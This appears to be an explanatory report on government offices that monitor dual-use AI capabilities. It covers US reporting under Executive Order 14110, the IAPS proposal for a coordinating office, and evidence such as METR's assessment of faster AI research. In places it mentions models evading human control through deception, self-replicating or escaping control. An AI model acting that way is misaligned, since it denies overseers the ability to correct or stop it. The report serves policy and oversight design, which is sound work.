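# Early government monitoring of dual-use AI capabilities: how small offices are set up and enlarged

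## What an early-monitoring office is meant to do

An early-monitoring office is a small government body that tracks what frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, can do. It warns other agencies when a model gains an ability that could cause serious harm. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union each have offices that do part of this work, usually alongside other duties such as writing standards or enforcing rules. Staff read companies' test results, run or commission their own tests, decide which findings need a quick response and pass those findings to the agencies able to act.

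### Dual-use capabilities and the tests that find them

The office monitors dual-use capabilities, which are abilities of an AI model that could seriously threaten security or public safety and may also help defenders. Finding flaws in software is one example. Any large program contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider take control of the machine that runs it. A model that can find these mistakes and write code to exploit them is useful to a criminal who wants to shut down a hospital's network, and just as useful to the company that maintains the program, which can correct them first. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, point to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, and add that releasing a similar model without warning would probably have been legal.

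The same problem arises in biology. A model that can correct a beginner's laboratory errors, or suggest changes to a virus's genes, could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and vaccine researchers want the same help. But defenders in biology need far longer to use it. A software company can ship a correction in days, whereas the first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, which was a record. A capability jump is an improvement in a dual-use capability so large and sudden that existing defences or plans are no longer adequate.

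Developers, governments and outside bodies look for these abilities with evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do. In a cyber evaluation, the tester might put the model in a sealed-off network, give it a program with a known flaw and count how often it breaks in without human help. Biological tests tend to be more indirect, to avoid making a pathogen. Testers ask the model questions about laboratory faults that normally only experienced scientists can answer, or they give beginners a harmless stand-in task and compare those who have the model's help with those who do not. Evaluation before a model's general release is called pre-deployment testing. A high score is fairly strong evidence that the model has the ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a different prompt, more computing time or better tools may reveal an ability the first attempt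 missed.

### Finders, coordinators and defenders

*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), a memo proposing a fifteen-person office in the US Commerce Department, divides the work of warning among three roles. A finder is whoever first identifies a dual-use capability, whether a developer, an outside evaluator or a government tester. A coordinator is the office that receives reports of such capabilities, sorts them by how urgently someone must act (triage) and passes them on. A defender is an agency, company or other body that can reduce the harm. An early-monitoring office is mainly a coordinator, but it is also a finder if it has its own testers.

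A model's developer usually discovers its dual-use capabilities. The developer's staff have the model before anyone else, watch its scores during training, test it to decide what safeguards it needs, and often use it in their own work well before customers can. But Kraprayoon and colleagues point out that capabilities can arise undetected both during development and after release, so they also list independent security researchers as possible finders. Neither group reliably tells the government. Researchers may not know whom to contact and may publish the discovery online instead, while companies may keep quiet for fear of leaking trade secrets or attracting regulators' attention.

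How defenders can use a few weeks' or months' notice depends on the capability. If a model can find flaws in the software that runs power stations, its developer can hold back the release or limit it to vetted users while the software's maintainers use the model to find and patch the flaws. For a biological capability, health agencies can order diagnostic tests, stockpile drugs and start work on a vaccine. Kraprayoon and colleagues also suggest targeted export controls to keep the capability from foreign adversaries. Governments can also brief their allies. Winter and Bullock mention that the UK's AI institute shares its pre-deployment evaluation results with the US Commerce Department's AI testing body. All of this assumes that the developer still controls the model. If a foreign intelligence service has already stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), holding back the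 release achieves very little.

A capability report describes what an AI model can do, ideally before the model has harmed anyone and often with no specific target in view. Governments already collect two other kinds of report that sound similar. An incident report describes something that has happened, such as a break-in where the attackers used an AI model. A software vulnerability report describes a flaw in a particular product and goes to whoever can fix it. Suppose a tester learns that a new model can break into a popular make of router. The flaw belongs in a vulnerability report to the manufacturer, which fixes it and closes the case. The model's ability to break into one router after another, for a few dollars each, belongs in a capability report, because all the other manufacturers have the same problem and do not know it yet. If criminals use the model to break into routers before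 the manufacturers fix them, the victims file incident reports.

The argument for capability reports is that they arrive early enough to prevent an incident. Kraprayoon and colleagues base their proposal on this argument, though they want separate channels for other kinds of report. Unlike a report of an incident that has already happened, a capability report contains a forecast. Someone has to judge whether what a model did in a test would work against a real target and whether anyone would try it, so a coordinator will sometimes raise false alarms.

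### How quickly a capability can change

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, illustrate how quickly AI capabilities can improve. The test places a model in unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by experiment. Humans can solve every game. Frontier models scored under 1% in March. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's best model scored 62.7% on the standard setup by 3 September. That model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3% in November, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

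Those lower figures come from the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it saves. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on an adapted setup that preserves the model's earlier reasoning from one move to the next. In ARC Prize's September results, the same model at the same level of reasoning effort scored 54.8% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one, for less than half the cost. An official who saw only the first score would have badly underrated the model.

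The ordinary US federal budget process takes much longer than eight months. Agencies start drafting a budget request well over a year before the fiscal year it covers, which begins on 1 October. An office that saw the March score and requested more staff through this process would have received the money in October 2027 at the earliest, about nineteen months later and almost a year after a model reached the top of the scale. Congress can vote extra money sooner, and agencies can move some funds around, but both require someone senior to already believe the matter is urgent.

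ARC-AGI-3 does not test dangerous abilities, and models can improve quickly on one test and slowly on another. Scores on a new test may also start low partly because no developer has yet prepared a model for that kind of task. The scores are good evidence that a measured ability can go from almost nothing to better than most people within a year, but they do not show how often this happens with abilities involving pathogens or power stations.

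### An acceleration that began inside a company

The rise on ARC-AGI-3 happened in public, but the best evidence that a change of pace can begin out of public view is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside the company for eleven weeks. They held some fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment.

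METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. It based this on Anthropic's own version of an index that combines scores from many tests. METR estimated that the index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

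The direction of the change is better supported than its size. Alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR's possible explanations for that gap, as reported by Bot Mutiny, are that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that its models are less tuned to tests than its rivals' models. Where the acceleration was visible matters more to a monitoring office. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that there was a single step up and the pace was otherwise unchanged. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out, but outsiders do not normally see those scores.

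Readers of the assessment cannot check much of it either. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material could help other AI developers go faster. METR kept its highest-level conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Mowshowitz, the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

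A smaller gap of the same kind had opened in August. In its public risk report that month, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version the company put its central estimate just under 2 and called it plausible that it had passed 2; METR calculated 1.97 from figures in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A government that relied on the public report would have had the less alarming account for about three months.

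Better public testing may not close the gap. Later in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment. An office with a secure channel and a standing right to request such material could read it routinely.

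### Capacity before powers

Winter and Bullock make the most developed argument for setting up such an office before anyone is sure it is needed. They start from four assumptions. AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did may arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what abilities and risks it will bring, or which rules would suit it. A technology with such large military uses will eventually need some government oversight. The institutions to provide that oversight take years to build. They conclude that governments should hold back from heavy regulation for now and build the capacity to regulate well later, by setting up reporting channels, protecting whistleblowers, testing AI systems, recruiting staff and forming links with allies. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and the work would slow innovation very little.

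The argument depends most on the fourth assumption, which is also the easiest to defend. Hiring scarce specialists, setting up secure places to test models and drafting lawful, flexible authorities all take a long time, and the ARC-AGI-3 figures suggest that there is little time to spare. The argument about money is weaker. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend almost without limit because even a 5% chance of some benefit would repay the cost many times over. That reasoning would justify nearly any budget for any office, so it does not help a minister choose between fifteen staff and fifteen hundred.

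Winter and Bullock also discuss the worry that regulators who gain new capacity will look for reasons to use it; regulators with hammers may "hallucinate nails". They answer that their measures are mostly ways of learning things, with few powers that could easily be abused, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. This answer is persuasive for testing and recruitment, but less so for compulsory reports, which are already a power over companies and which, they admit, could become a burden if badly designed. An office that learns of a dangerous capability will also come under pressure to act.

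A more ordinary risk is that the office has too little to do. Kraprayoon and colleagues acknowledged in June 2024 that evaluations of the best models at the time gave no immediate cause for concern. An office that opened that summer would have had forms to design and contacts to make, but probably few urgent reports to handle. When specialists have little to do, they tend to leave, and legislators look for savings. An office that opens after capabilities have become alarming has plenty of work but struggles to staff it, because AI companies can pay many times a government salary and public hiring is slow.

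Kraprayoon and colleagues propose starting with fire-alarm monitoring, a light system meant to catch large jumps in capability but not every small improvement. If evidence of danger accumulates, the office would expand to continuous monitoring, which also tracks gradual improvements between model releases. Starting small makes it much cheaper to start early. However, the office may not be able to grow in time, because it would have to expand quickly while companies and other agencies are trying to hire the same few people.

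### Four design questions

A small office's ability to give useful warning and to grow depends on choices its founders make at the start. One is the legal basis. An executive decision can create an office in weeks, but the next government can end it just as fast. A statutory basis, meaning a law passed by a legislature, takes far longer to obtain and is harder to undo. Another choice is the reporting rules, which set who must tell the office what, how soon and in what form, and whether the duty covers models that a company uses internally but has not released.

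A coordinator needs links to other agencies because it cannot patch a hospital's computers or order a vaccine itself. It needs to know in advance which defender will take a given report and have a secure way to send it. Winter and Bullock doubt that governments could set up such arrangements at short notice in an emergency. The office also needs expertise, which depends on whom it can hire and what it can pay them. Its staff must know enough to question a developer's account of its own tests and to notice, for instance, that a score of 54.8% came from the less favourable of two setups.

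## Reporting to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023 to 2025

The first American duty to report dual-use capabilities lasted less than fifteen months. It came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2(a)(i) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which is best known for running export controls, took on the work.

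### Who had to report

The order's definition, printed in the Federal Register (2023), covers large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. Its examples are helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against misuse, which makes sense for monitoring because users often find ways round them.

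A company cannot apply this definition before training because it does not yet know what the model will be able to do. Section 4.2(b) therefore added thresholds based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the threshold was 10^23.

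A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter (weight) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. By that rule, a model with a trillion parameters would pass 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. The order also required owners of computing clusters with a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 operations per second to report the clusters' location and total computing power. At that speed, a cluster would take between eleven and twelve days to perform 10^26 operations and about seventeen minutes to perform 10^23. Real training runs are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

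Computation is very useful as a trigger because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and officials can compare the figure with the company's hardware. But it is a crude measure of danger, because better training methods produce the same ability with fewer operations, and better tools can add abilities after training. A fixed threshold can therefore miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones. The order told Commerce to update the thresholds regularly. In September 2024 the bureau estimated that between zero and fifteen companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. It also thought the general model threshold was higher than the computation used to train "all or virtually all models in use".

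### What companies had to disclose

Companies had to describe their current and planned training, who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected the training and the weights from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report the results of red-team testing, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully, and explain what they had done in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the US centre for AI testing, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and exploits, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

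This duty applied whether or not a model was released, so it covered models that a company used only internally. Section 4.2 required companies to report the tests they had run but did not itself require them to run any, so a developer that had never tested whether its model could help with a biological weapon had no result to report.

On 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal analysis from July 2024, notes that Commerce had announced the reporting on social media but published no further details.

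### The draft rule of September 2024

Because a survey covers an industry at only one moment, the bureau proposed a regulation to make the reporting continuous, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Every quarter, a company would email the bureau if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do so within six months. The bureau would reply with questions on the topics in the order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would then have 14 days to supply anything missing and seven days to clarify an answer. A company whose reportable activity had stopped would have to confirm this for seven more quarters.

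This timetable suited industrial statistics better than early warning. If a developer found on 16 July that its new model could break into the control systems of power stations, its next notification would be due on 15 October. Even if the bureau sent its questions that day, the answers might not arrive until mid-November, four months after the discovery. The draft also left biological models to a separate survey, although biology is the field where defenders need the longest notice.

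The bureau expected reporting to take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year (Federal Register, 2024). Divided among fifteen companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two working weeks a quarter for one employee. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the largest American business lobby, nevertheless argued that the bureau had not justified quarterly reports and asked for annual ones. Annual reports would have given little warning, since a company can train, release and replace a model within a year. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, asked in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development* for a voluntary way for individual employees and third parties to report as well. The bureau had not proposed one.

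The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and the bureau never issued a final rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not finalised. A proposed rule is not binding, so companies were never required to report quarterly.

### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Because an executive order cannot by itself give a president new power over private companies, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Section 705 allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the act and to study what American industry can supply for defence. The bureau had mostly used this power to survey particular industries. LawAI found that the bureau last surveyed the AI sector in 1994.

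In the draft rule, the bureau argued that makers of aircraft, missiles, satellites and security software already used AI and would come to depend on the most capable models, so the government needed to know who was building these models, how reliably they worked and how well their developers protected them. The government also had to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons, which meant knowing what dangerous abilities developers had found. Only this last reason amounts to early warning. The bureau could have supported it better by citing the second sentence of the act's definition of national defence, which the draft rule omits. That sentence includes the protection of critical infrastructure, so it would readily cover the threat from a model that can break into power stations.

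Politicians' objections were not very strong. Senator Mike Rounds said "there's not a national emergency" on AI (Politico, *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order*, 2024). But the Defense Production Act also applies in peacetime, as Mehra, one of the order's sternest critics, makes clear in *Executive Orders on AI* (2025). The policy analyst Neil Chilson warned at a House hearing in March 2024 that the government could now watch an entire industry for risks unrelated to production (The Washington Times, 2024). Representative Gerry Connolly defended Biden for acting alone because "this is not a serious Congress". That may explain why Biden used an old statute, but it does not show that the statute allowed what he did.

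LawAI considered several of the public objections legally dubious, but it saw a more serious problem in the order's demand for reports "on an ongoing basis" with no end date, because earlier surveys had been one-off. When Congress renewed the act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush complained that collecting such data in peacetime would intrude on American businesses. His remark has no legal force, but it shows how unusual the new duty was. The wording of section 705 partly supports the government, because it lets the president require reports and record-keeping and sets no limit on how often, but past practice favours the critics.

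Mehra argues more broadly that section 705 exists to help administer an act meant to secure supplies for defence, and AI is not in short supply. Mehra suspects that the information would mostly have helped officials design future regulation. A court might also have applied the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find a power of great economic or political importance in vague statutory language. The argument is weaker when applied to section 4.2 alone. Mehra says the reporting duty was meant to reduce discrimination and job losses, among other aims, but these come from the order's general statements of purpose, while section 4.2 concerns weapons, software exploits and the theft of models. A few weeks of paperwork for at most fifteen rich companies also does not look like a question of great economic importance. Mehra accepts, too, that courts might defer to a president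 who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to protect against foreign adversaries.

Later writers distinguished requiring reports about a model from making stronger demands on companies. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, doubt that the Defense Production Act lets the government compel a company to hand over a model for vetting, though they accept that it covers gathering information from firms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, calls Biden's reporting duty far more modest than using the act to force a company to supply its technology. A narrow duty to report security tests would probably have had a fair chance of surviving a court challenge, with its indefinite length as the weakest point. Nobody had sued by July 2024, and the revocation six months later left judges with nothing to decide. The act is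 also temporary. Rozenshtein wrote in February 2026 that its latest extension ran until that September.

### What happened to a report after it arrived

Even if its legal authority had been secure, the bureau would have been poorly placed to warn anyone. Section 4.2 required Commerce to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence about the thresholds, but did not require it to triage reports or pass them to defenders. Kraprayoon and colleagues observed in June 2024 that the bureau also lacked the resources to act as a coordinator and shared little information with other parts of government, which is why they wanted to add their proposed office to the bureau.

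If a company had reported that its model could find flaws in hospital software, officials would have had to decide for themselves whether to call the cybersecurity agency, the health department or the software's maintainers, and how much to tell them. Section 705 prohibits publishing or disclosing survey information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm national defence. This protection makes companies more willing to be candid. The bureau could still share some information within government, since it had long carried out surveys at the request of the armed services and other agencies, but passing a developer's test results to a private software company would have been much harder.

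The draft rule contains an estimate of the companies' workload but no figure for the bureau's own staff. Nearly eight months after sending out its first survey, the bureau asked the public how it should collect and store the information, which it called extremely sensitive.

### The revocation and what survived

President Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Kraprayoon and colleagues had warned seven months earlier that the next administration might overturn the reporting requirements.

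No part of the compulsory reporting survived. The survey power in section 705 did, because it belongs to a statute, and a later president could have used it to send out a new survey. The US centre also continued its separate work. The computing threshold reappeared in an export rule that the bureau published a week before Trump took office. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains that companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained on more than 10^26 operations. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffery Kessler, the official in charge of the bureau, told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule, which companies had been due to follow from 15 May 2025. A White House order took up similar tasks in 2026 but made oversight of advanced models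 voluntary.

Biden's order produced a working survey in 88 days, but a single signature later removed the reporting duty behind it. An executive order can therefore be a good way to learn quickly what companies can report, but it is a poor basis for a warning channel that other agencies must rely on for years. Outsiders cannot judge whether the reports were useful, because their contents stayed confidential.

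A final regulation would have been somewhat harder to undo, since repealing one normally takes another published rule and some months of work. The bureau had only 101 days between the end of the comment period and Trump's inauguration. Even if it had finished in time, the new Congress could have cancelled the rule with simple majorities and the president's signature, under a law that covers regulations issued late in an outgoing president's term.

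## The 2024 proposal for a fifteen-person reporting office

In June 2024, five months after the Commerce Department sent AI companies its first survey, the think tank IAPS published *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee, Jam Kraprayoon and colleagues. The study proposes a coordinator, which the government lacked, and sets out how reports of a dangerous AI capability should get from the person who discovers it to the agency that can respond. On 26 June the Federation of American Scientists published a shorter memo by Kraprayoon and colleagues, which condenses the study into two requests to Congress. The first is to fund a coordinating office inside the Bureau of Industry and Security and require developers of advanced models to report to it. The second is to name an agency to lead the response to each kind of threat.

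The researchers drew up a first list of problems from published material and tested it with 66 experts from government, AI companies, civil society and universities. Seven took part in a pilot workshop, and the rest gave individual interviews. Their criticisms changed the plan a good deal. Interviews like these are a good way to find practical obstacles, such as a researcher's fear of prosecution, but not to measure how often those obstacles stop someone from reporting. The study also covers only American companies, laws and agencies.

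### Four gaps

The researchers found gaps in evaluation, reporting, coordination and defence. The evaluation gap was a shortage of reliable tests and of agreement about which results were worrying. Several interviewees doubted that existing tests captured the risks they had in mind. Interviewees also said that a test written for one company's model was hard to run on another's. The researchers did not try to close this gap. They assumed that usable tests exist and will improve, and asked Congress to pay for more testing staff at the US AI Safety Institute, as the US centre was then called. The whole plan depends on that assumption, because a coordinator who receives the results of a poor test will pass on false reassurance.

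The reporting gap came from the risks, some of them legal, that people face when they report what they find. A researcher who gets nuclear secrets out of a model might break the Atomic Energy Act or the Espionage Act. Confirming that a model can design an illegal drug may require making the drug. Company employees had no whistleblower protection specific to AI, and many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

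The coordination gap was that no federal body had the responsibility and funding to collect reports and pass them on. Companies did not coordinate among themselves either, because they feared losing trade secrets and did not know whether antitrust law allowed rivals to compare test results. The defence gap was uncertainty about who would act. Health and cybersecurity agencies could extend their work to cover AI, but no agency was clearly responsible for models that deceive their users or operate without human control.

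### From finder to defender

The plan's sequence comes from coordinated vulnerability disclosure in cybersecurity. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and delays publication until the maker has had time to fix it. Under the IAPS plan, someone who found a dual-use capability would privately tell the coordinator, who would alert the right defenders before the news became public.

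The comparison is loose, because a rival laboratory may reproduce a model's ability within months, and the people who need protection often have no connection with the developer. The coordinator therefore has to identify the defenders, which takes more knowledge than forwarding a message to a manufacturer.

According to IAPS, early notice is useful only if attackers either don't know that the ability exists or have no access to a model that has it. If the danger is that the model itself escapes control, its developer must also have enough security to contain it.

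In the memo's example, a company discovers during development that its model can find and exploit flaws in simulated computer systems without human help. The company tells the coordinator, who passes the report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA confirms that the model can find certain flaws in old systems still in use. It then signs a contract with the developer and infrastructure companies to search those systems regularly and patch what the model finds. The study adds an ending in which a foreign adversary builds a similar model a year later and attacks American infrastructure with very little effect.

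That year of warning is much of the reason for the good outcome. With only two months, CISA might have had time to confirm the capability and sign the contract, but not to repair many power stations.

The study's biological example leaves less time. Academic researchers testing a biological design tool before its release find that it can design dangerous proteins unlike any known ones. Companies that make DNA to order mostly screen for orders that resemble known pathogens, so they would miss these designs. Forecasts suggest that many others could build a similar tool within six to twelve months, and some might release it openly. Government laboratories verify the finding, agencies ask the developer to restrict access, and scientists start work on screening based on what a protein does. Some of that work would probably be unfinished when the next tool appeared.

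### What $8 million would buy

Kraprayoon and colleagues put the office's first annual budget at $8 million. Fifteen full-time staff at $400,000 each would cost $6 million. Technology and infrastructure, including the first systems for receiving and sharing reports, would cost $1.5 million. Outreach, such as meetings of the lead agencies, would cost $300,000, and staff training would cost $200,000. The researchers based these figures on the president's fiscal year 2025 budget request for CISA's management of software vulnerabilities, scaled to an office of fifteen people. The $400,000 must cover much more than salary, since the law caps most federal salaries at less than half that amount.

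The money would pay for sorting reports and helping companies comply, but not for independent tests. The US AI Safety Institute or the lead agencies would run those tests and would need their own budgets. The coordinator would be cheap partly because other agencies would pay to check what companies told it.

The office was to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year on its $8 million budget, or $80,000 per report for 100 reports and $8,000 for 1,000. The researchers expected most early reports to come from the five to ten companies with the most advanced models, each testing several kinds of capability roughly every quarter. They expected few reports from whistleblowers and possibly many from the public, though most of the public's reports would be less credible.

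If eight companies each ran four rounds of tests a year and filed a separate report on each of six risk areas after each round, the office would receive 192 reports a year. Suppose ten of the fifteen staff were analysts, each with 1,600 working hours a year after holidays and training, while the other five handled management, law, security and computing. The analysts would have 16,000 hours in total, or about 83 hours per report. If 1,000 reports arrived in a year, they would have 16 hours for each.

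In 83 hours, an analyst can read the test records, question the developer and consult a specialist. Sixteen hours is enough for a careful reading and a few phone calls. Ten companies instead of eight would raise the total to just 240 reports. The office would receive close to 1,000 only if companies tested far more often or outsiders sent in hundreds of reports.

Reports may also arrive in clusters rather than at the average rate. If all eight companies finished a round of tests in the same week, 48 reports would arrive together. Ten analysts who spent 83 hours on each report, in order of arrival, would need a whole quarter to clear them, and the one about power stations might come last. The same analysts could give all 48 a two-hour first look in less than two days. Even at the lower volume, the office would therefore need a rule for deciding which reports are urgent, which is why the researchers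 wanted standard report forms and triage categories.

### Four possible homes

The study lists four qualities that a coordinator needs: technical expertise, good relations with finders and defenders, independence from any one interest, and very strong information security. It concludes that no existing agency was an obvious choice for the role and compares four candidates.

| Candidate | Main advantages in 2024 | Main drawback |
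|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce Department | Already received companies' reports; knew AI hardware and its suppliers from export controls | Shared little information with other agencies |
| US AI Safety Institute, Commerce Department | Expected to have the strongest AI safety expertise; led a consortium of companies and civil society groups | Uncertain funding; no regulatory powers |
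| CISA, Department of Homeland Security | Already shared cyber threat information with most relevant agencies and with companies | Its own expertise lay mainly in cybersecurity |
| Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, Energy Department | Access to classified test facilities and nuclear weapons specialists | Much smaller than the others |

The institute's lack of regulatory powers could also be an advantage, because companies might speak more freely to a body that could not punish them. CISA had the further advantage that it could discuss a dangerous model with selected companies in private, because the Department of Homeland Security can exempt its advisory committees from the usual federal requirement to meet in public.

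The memo recommends the bureau, mainly because the bureau already received reports under President Biden's executive order. This was reasonable in June 2024, but it tied the proposal to a reporting duty that ended the following January. The institute survived the change of administration under a new name, and the Department of Commerce assigned it to coordinate evaluations with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies. In hindsight the institute looks like the safer choice, although an office that enforced compulsory reporting might have attracted more hostility than a testing team did.

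### Why one office receives reports and many respond

The plan puts reporting in one office because someone who makes a discovery may not know which agency it concerns. One office can also use a single form and consistent rules, so companies don't have to build separate relationships with half a dozen agencies. Companies could still contact other agencies directly.

Defence requires a wider range of expertise than a fifteen-person office could have. Someone who understands vaccine production is unlikely to know how to protect a power grid. The proposal therefore copies the arrangement for critical infrastructure, in which a federal agency with relevant expertise is responsible for each sector, such as the Energy Department for energy.

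The memo, in the Federation of American Scientists version with the complete list, proposes six working groups of agencies, companies and civil society organisations. Each would check the reports it received, prepare response plans and carry them out. The study suggests a lead agency for each group:

- **Chemical weapons:** the Department of Homeland Security.
- **Biological weapons:** the Department of Health and Human Services.
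- **Cyber-offence:** CISA.
- **Radiological and nuclear weapons:** the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department.
- **Deception, persuasion and political manipulation:** CISA.
- **Model autonomy and loss of control:** a special team inside the coordinating office.

With standing groups, the coordinator could send a report once to everyone who needed it, and the members would already know one another. The president could create the groups by executive order, so this part of the plan did not have to wait for Congress. If a threat could kill hundreds or thousands of people, responsibility would pass to the president and the National Security Council.

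Dividing the response among many agencies is difficult because a serious capability may concern more than one of them. For example, a model that can break into a laboratory's network and run its robots concerns both the health department and CISA. The coordinator could alert both, but it would have no authority to settle a disagreement about which should act first. The National Security Council could settle it, though the plan reserves the council for very severe risks.

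### Risks that no agency owns

Loss of control means an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it. No federal department has an established responsibility for this risk. The study proposes that the coordinator handle such risks, with a dedicated team for model autonomy, until someone finds a more suitable body. The memo gives the interim role to the US AI Safety Institute.

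The institute is the more plausible choice. A coordinator with fifteen staff would have to take analysts off incoming reports to run a response, and it would then be judging the urgency of reports it was also responsible for. The institute at least expected to employ people who test models. But neither body could shut down a company's computers, and the study recognises that the developer may be the most important defender in such a case.

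This creates a conflict of interest that does not arise with hospital software. The developer would discover the problem, report it and carry out most of the response, while having a commercial reason to call the problem minor. A government team could judge the problem independently if it had access to the model. Access matters more here than a large staff, but the plan leaves it to future funding of the institute.

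### If Congress did not act

The researchers wanted a law that made reporting compulsory, with penalties for missing or inaccurate reports. The requirement would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, but the office could change the figure. It might lower the threshold to 10^25 if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, or raise it to 10^27 if models at the old level proved harmless. The law would also protect whistleblowers, keep trade secrets out of public records and limit how reports could be used against the companies that filed them.

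Kraprayoon and colleagues suggested that, without such a law, companies could report voluntarily under contracts that the Department of Homeland Security already used for other information. A company would agree to share its test results, and agencies would promise to keep them secure, not use them in antitrust cases, and not share them with outsiders without permission. These promises can reassure a company that is willing to report, but because signing is voluntary, a company with something to hide can refuse.

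The last resort was an independent coordinator outside government. The memo names MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for federal agencies, and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has long coordinated reports of software flaws. An independent body could start without a new law or executive order and might hire faster. But it could not compel anyone to report, and it might need protection from antitrust suits if it shared information between competing companies. IAPS preferred a government office because the information would affect national security and need very strong protection.

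In 2024, a group of senators had proposed a broader information-sharing centre that would cover AI risks in general, modelled on bodies through which companies in one industry warn each other about cyberattacks. The IAPS researchers feared that it would receive so many reports of so many kinds that urgent ones would wait too long. The workload calculation supports this concern, since even 1,000 reports would leave a fifteen-person office with two working days for each.

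### From fire alarm to continuous monitoring

The office would begin with fire-alarm monitoring and move to continuous monitoring if models proved more dangerous or reports became numerous. It would then accept reports from more kinds of finder and examine products built on models as well as the models themselves. It would also track improvements that developers make after training, such as better software tools. Lead agencies would exchange information with developers more often and adjust their defences as models' abilities grew.

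Several of the 66 experts objected that small gains can add up to a serious danger without setting off an alarm. Suppose the office raises an alarm when a new model scores at least 20 percentage points higher than its predecessor on a test of breaking into networks. The first model scores 10%. Its developer releases six more in a year, each scoring 8 points higher than the last. The final model scores 58%, and no release has triggered the alarm.

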